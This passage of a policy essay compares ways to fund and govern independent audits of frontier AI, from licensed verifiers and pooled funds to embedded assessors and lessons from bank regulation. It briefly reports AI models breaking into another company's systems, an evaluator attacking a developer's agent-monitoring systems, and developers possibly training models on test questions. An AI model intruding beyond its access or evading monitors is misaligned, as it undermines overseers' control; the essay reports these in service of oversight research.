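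The Federation prefers private auditors to government ones because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It argues that Congress should at least make sure agencies can oversee the private bodies. The concern about independence is fair, given what has happened to the government's AI testing centre. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure, and it would control every auditor's work.

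Tech Policy Press published a simpler plan, in which developers would pool money in an "AI Assessment Fund". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would convene the founding members to make the first payments. The fund could start quickly, but the companies being tested would be setting up the fund that pays their testers.

### Licensed private verifiers

US states have begun to legislate for "independent verification organisations", private bodies licensed by the government to check AI systems. A California law enacted in September 2026 lets such bodies apply for official status but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five. Companies that pass verification there can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a lenient verifier could save its client money in court as well as protect its reputation.

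Illinois goes furthest, requiring large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 2028 by someone "financially independent" of them. But the law also requires each developer to "retain" the auditor, which normally means choosing and paying it. An auditor paid by the developer can hardly be financially independent of it in the ordinary sense, so the law's effect will depend on how strictly officials and courts read that phrase. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require checks every six months by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department.

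The most detailed plan for removing the developer's choice comes from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. It would work as follows:

1. A law makes companies pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale.
2. The fund's administrator invites bids. Each verifier submits a plan stating its question, its methods and the evidence it needs.
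3. An independent committee judges the bids on technical quality and security before comparing prices. If several verifiers qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
4. The company may object that a verifier has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it may not choose another.
5. The administrator pays the verifier for completing stages of the work, without seeing the findings.
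6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier can block.

This design is closer to the Gujarat experiment than the other designs are, because it combines assignment, a common fund and repeat tests. It also lets a verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer then could not pass by withholding information, as Arconic did when it kept its poor fire-test results from the certifier.

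The public, however, would see only a short statement of what the verifier had tested, the overall result and its limits. The company and the body that licenses verifiers would receive the full report. Kalkar and colleagues want the findings to serve as evidence, with regulators and courts deciding what to do about a failure. This would keep the verifier out of decisions about release, but the system would work only as well as the laws behind it.

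Critics can reasonably object to the plan's complexity. It needs a licensing body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, bodies to certify individual evaluators, and institutions to check the tests themselves. Many of these do not exist, while leading developers release a new model about every two months. There are also few people to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff testing frontier AI for safety. Changing who pays will also not alter the fact that many independent evaluators know developers' employees socially and share their views on which risks matter.

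Kalkar and colleagues reply that the rules can be phased in as methods and institutions mature. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain business from such a fund, though under the plan verifiers would also face random inspections and could lose their licences.

Voluntary funds can copy parts of this design. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. Meta initially put in $130 million to cover six years. A donor can't take money back from such a trust over a decision it dislikes, but it can refuse to add more later.

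### Government examiners with private help

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that the government examine frontier models itself and use private verifiers as a supplement. Taxes or a levy could fund the examinations, and no company could replace the examiner with a more lenient one. Government examiners can also use classified knowledge about weapons that a private laboratory may never see.

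Critics can object that the government is poorly prepared to test frontier AI. Its testing centre has $10 million a year, and the White House has stopped it from publishing. Supporters can answer that private verifiers would add capacity, and that a second set of findings would make it harder for officials to suppress the first. In a survey for Virginia's legislature, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated a mixed system at least as highly as private verifiers alone for catching real harms.

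The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in Congress from June 2026, would give the job of licensing private verifiers mainly to the government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A verifier might then hesitate to contradict the centre's own tests, because the centre could revoke its licence. A separate licensing body would avoid this conflict and let private verifiers serve as a check on the government's work.

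### Rules for the testers themselves

Eight research and testing organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and the forum issued its own rules, the AEF-1 standard, that month. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) states that an evaluator needs sufficient access to the model, enough computing power and time, and control over its methods and conclusions. Its pay must not depend on the results, and it must disclose its conflicts of interest.

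SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI could help people make biological weapons, says it asks companies to cover the cost of some tests, takes no money for others, and discloses in every public report whether the company paid. Developers can read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions to itself and compares scores on these with scores on questions it has shared, which can reveal whether a developer has trained a model on the test.

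*Frontier AI Auditing* would add several rules from financial auditing. Testing organisations would publish registers of their staff's ties to developers and avoid selling consultancy to the companies they audit. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. The lead auditor might also sign the findings personally, a practice that has improved the quality of financial audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to find an auditor that accepts weaker terms.

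The field is too small to apply all of these rules strictly. A long waiting period could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, so the paper proposes letting a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor from outside the company.

Auditors still want repeat business under such rules, so *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying on the audited company. Options include levies and payment by insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. Under the accord signed in September, by contrast, each company finds its own auditor.

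AEF-1 also helps only evaluators to whom a developer has already given access. Adan and colleagues distinguish money an evaluator controls for an agreed period, such as a charitable grant, from computing credits that a company can withdraw at any time. In one of the three joint exercises by government AI institutes that they studied, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing. The countries leading the exercise ran the models, and the published record does not show Kenya's institute running any. Similarly, a test fund that pays only for staff would leave evaluators dependent on developers for the models and the computers to run them on.

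### Assessors inside the companies

A newer arrangement gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. The investigators could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

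In October the arrangement at Anthropic became ongoing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-member METR team, which the company compared to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. This makes Accenture's position awkward, because it also earns money helping businesses use Anthropic's models.

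OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says that each will work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Some delays are sensible, for example while engineers fix a flaw that attackers could use. But with a new model every two months or so, a long delay could hold back a warning until after the model it concerns has been replaced.

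METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It therefore has little revenue to lose, but it could lose its access because no law requires either company to keep its assessors. A resident bank examiner, by contrast, has legal powers and works for a regulator the bank cannot dismiss.

So far METR has been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, METR reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of causing such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", wording it would probably have softened if it had feared losing access.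 It also thought, partly because of non-public examples, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR did accept the company's main conclusion, so this was not the hardest test of its candour. The next month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was slightly more critical. It again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A finding that a model was too dangerous to keep using would be a stronger test, because the company would have much more to lose from publication.

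Redactions may be a bigger problem than timidity. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up their work, which is plausible because the assessment measured how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. But the redactions meant that readers had to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

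METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe which conclusions depended on them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it also published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. Readers could see what METR had changed after discussions with the company, which they could not do with BRE's report on the Celotex wall.

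Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter and would let developers redact only sensitive information. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board. As the system matures, concerns the board did not resolve would go to a government body. At present the developer decides what to do about a bad finding, and public embarrassment is the main penalty for ignoring it.

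### How the designs compare

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the tester | Who can stop paying | Who may publish | Who acts on a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody has to | The developer |
| Hassabis's watchdog | Developers together | The watchdog does the testing | Any developer at first, none later | Not settled | The developer at first, the watchdog later |
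| Federation's clearinghouse | Developers that join | The clearinghouse | Any developer | Depends on the clearinghouse's rules | The developer, unless another law applies |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | Companies, by law | The fund's administrator | Nobody, legally | A short public statement only | Regulators and courts |
| Government examination | Taxpayers or a levy | The government | Congress | The government | The government, if it has the power |
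| Embedded assessors | Mostly donors in METR's case | The developer | Donors, while the developer can end access | The assessors, subject to redactions | The developer |

The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose gives developers the least control over the tester, while the embedded assessors have the deepest access and have published the most. A law could combine the two by letting a fund's administrator decide which assessors to place inside each company and for how long. Developers would worry more about their secrets if they couldn't choose who came in, so the assessors would have to pass security checks and face legal penalties for leaks.

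### What happened in financial regulation

The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks, offers a warning about funding oversight with fees from the firms being overseen. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's income between 2003 and 2008, about the level at which auditors would begin to worry about relying on a single client. According to a Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the agency's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008, but the agency did not force it to improve its lending. The agency's director called Washington Mutual his "largest constituent". The bank failed in September 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years later.

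The examiners had found the problems, but their superiors failed to act, so more thorough testing would not have been enough. An embedded assessor at an AI company could likewise write excellent reports that nobody acted on.

The leaders of the Office of Thrift Supervision believed in light regulation, which may partly explain the agency's leniency. But the agency also had a financial reason to be more accommodating than its rivals, because it collected fees from the banks it supervised, and banks could change regulators by changing the type of licence they held. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the agency this way in 2007. A single AI regulator would not have this problem within the United States, but several competing state licensing schemes might.

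FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan, has a mixed record. A review it commissioned found that it had missed opportunities to investigate the financier Allen Stanford's fraud of about $7 billion, despite credible warnings. But industry funding alone does not explain this failure, because the SEC, a government agency whose budget Congress sets, missed Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud despite repeated complaints.

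FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, but brokers can apply to have customer complaints erased. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had complaints erased were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA has since tightened the process. An AI watchdog could avoid this problem by keeping every failed test on the public record and adding a note if the developer later fixed the fault.

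### A levy that companies cannot leave

The European Union already charges the largest online platforms and search engines for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, which sets rules on matters such as illegal content and advertising, the European Commission estimates its supervision costs each year and divides them among the companies, largely according to how many users they have. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual profit, which would be €5 million on a profit of €10 billion.

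A platform that dislikes the Commission's findings can't take its fee to another supervisor, so p, the rise in the chance that the client leaves, is close to zero. But it can go to court. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission calculated their 2023 fees, and the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions on 10 September 2025. The court ruled that the method for counting users was too important to set in decisions addressed to individual companies, and that the Commission should have adopted it as a general rule, which the European Parliament and member states can block. The court kept the fees in force for a limited time while the Commission corrected the procedure.

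The ruling did not question the principle that platforms should pay. The levy also does not seem to have made the Commission reluctant to act against the companies that pay it, though the evidence is a single episode. Six weeks after Meta and TikTok won the judgment, the Commission announced preliminary findings that both had broken the Act by making it too hard for researchers to obtain public data.

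The cap on fees would suit AI less well because it depends on profit. A platform that reports a loss can pay nothing, and Meta complained that this left profitable companies to cover the rest. AI developers often spend heavily for years before they make a profit, so the developer of the most dangerous model on the market might contribute nothing to testing it. Revenue or spending on computing power would be a fairer basis for the cap, though companies would still argue about how to measure either.

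A levy on frontier AI would also fall on very few companies. Suppose Congress raised $100 million a year, the sum that Representative Jay Obernolte suggested for the government's testing centre, and charged developers according to revenue. A company with 40 per cent of the revenue would pay $40 million, a much larger share than Washington Mutual paid its regulator. The company could not withdraw the money, but it could delay payment in court or lobby Congress to lower the rate. A reserve covering a year of testing would let the tester keep working through a dispute, and a formula fixed in law for several years would give the company fewer chances to seek changes to it.
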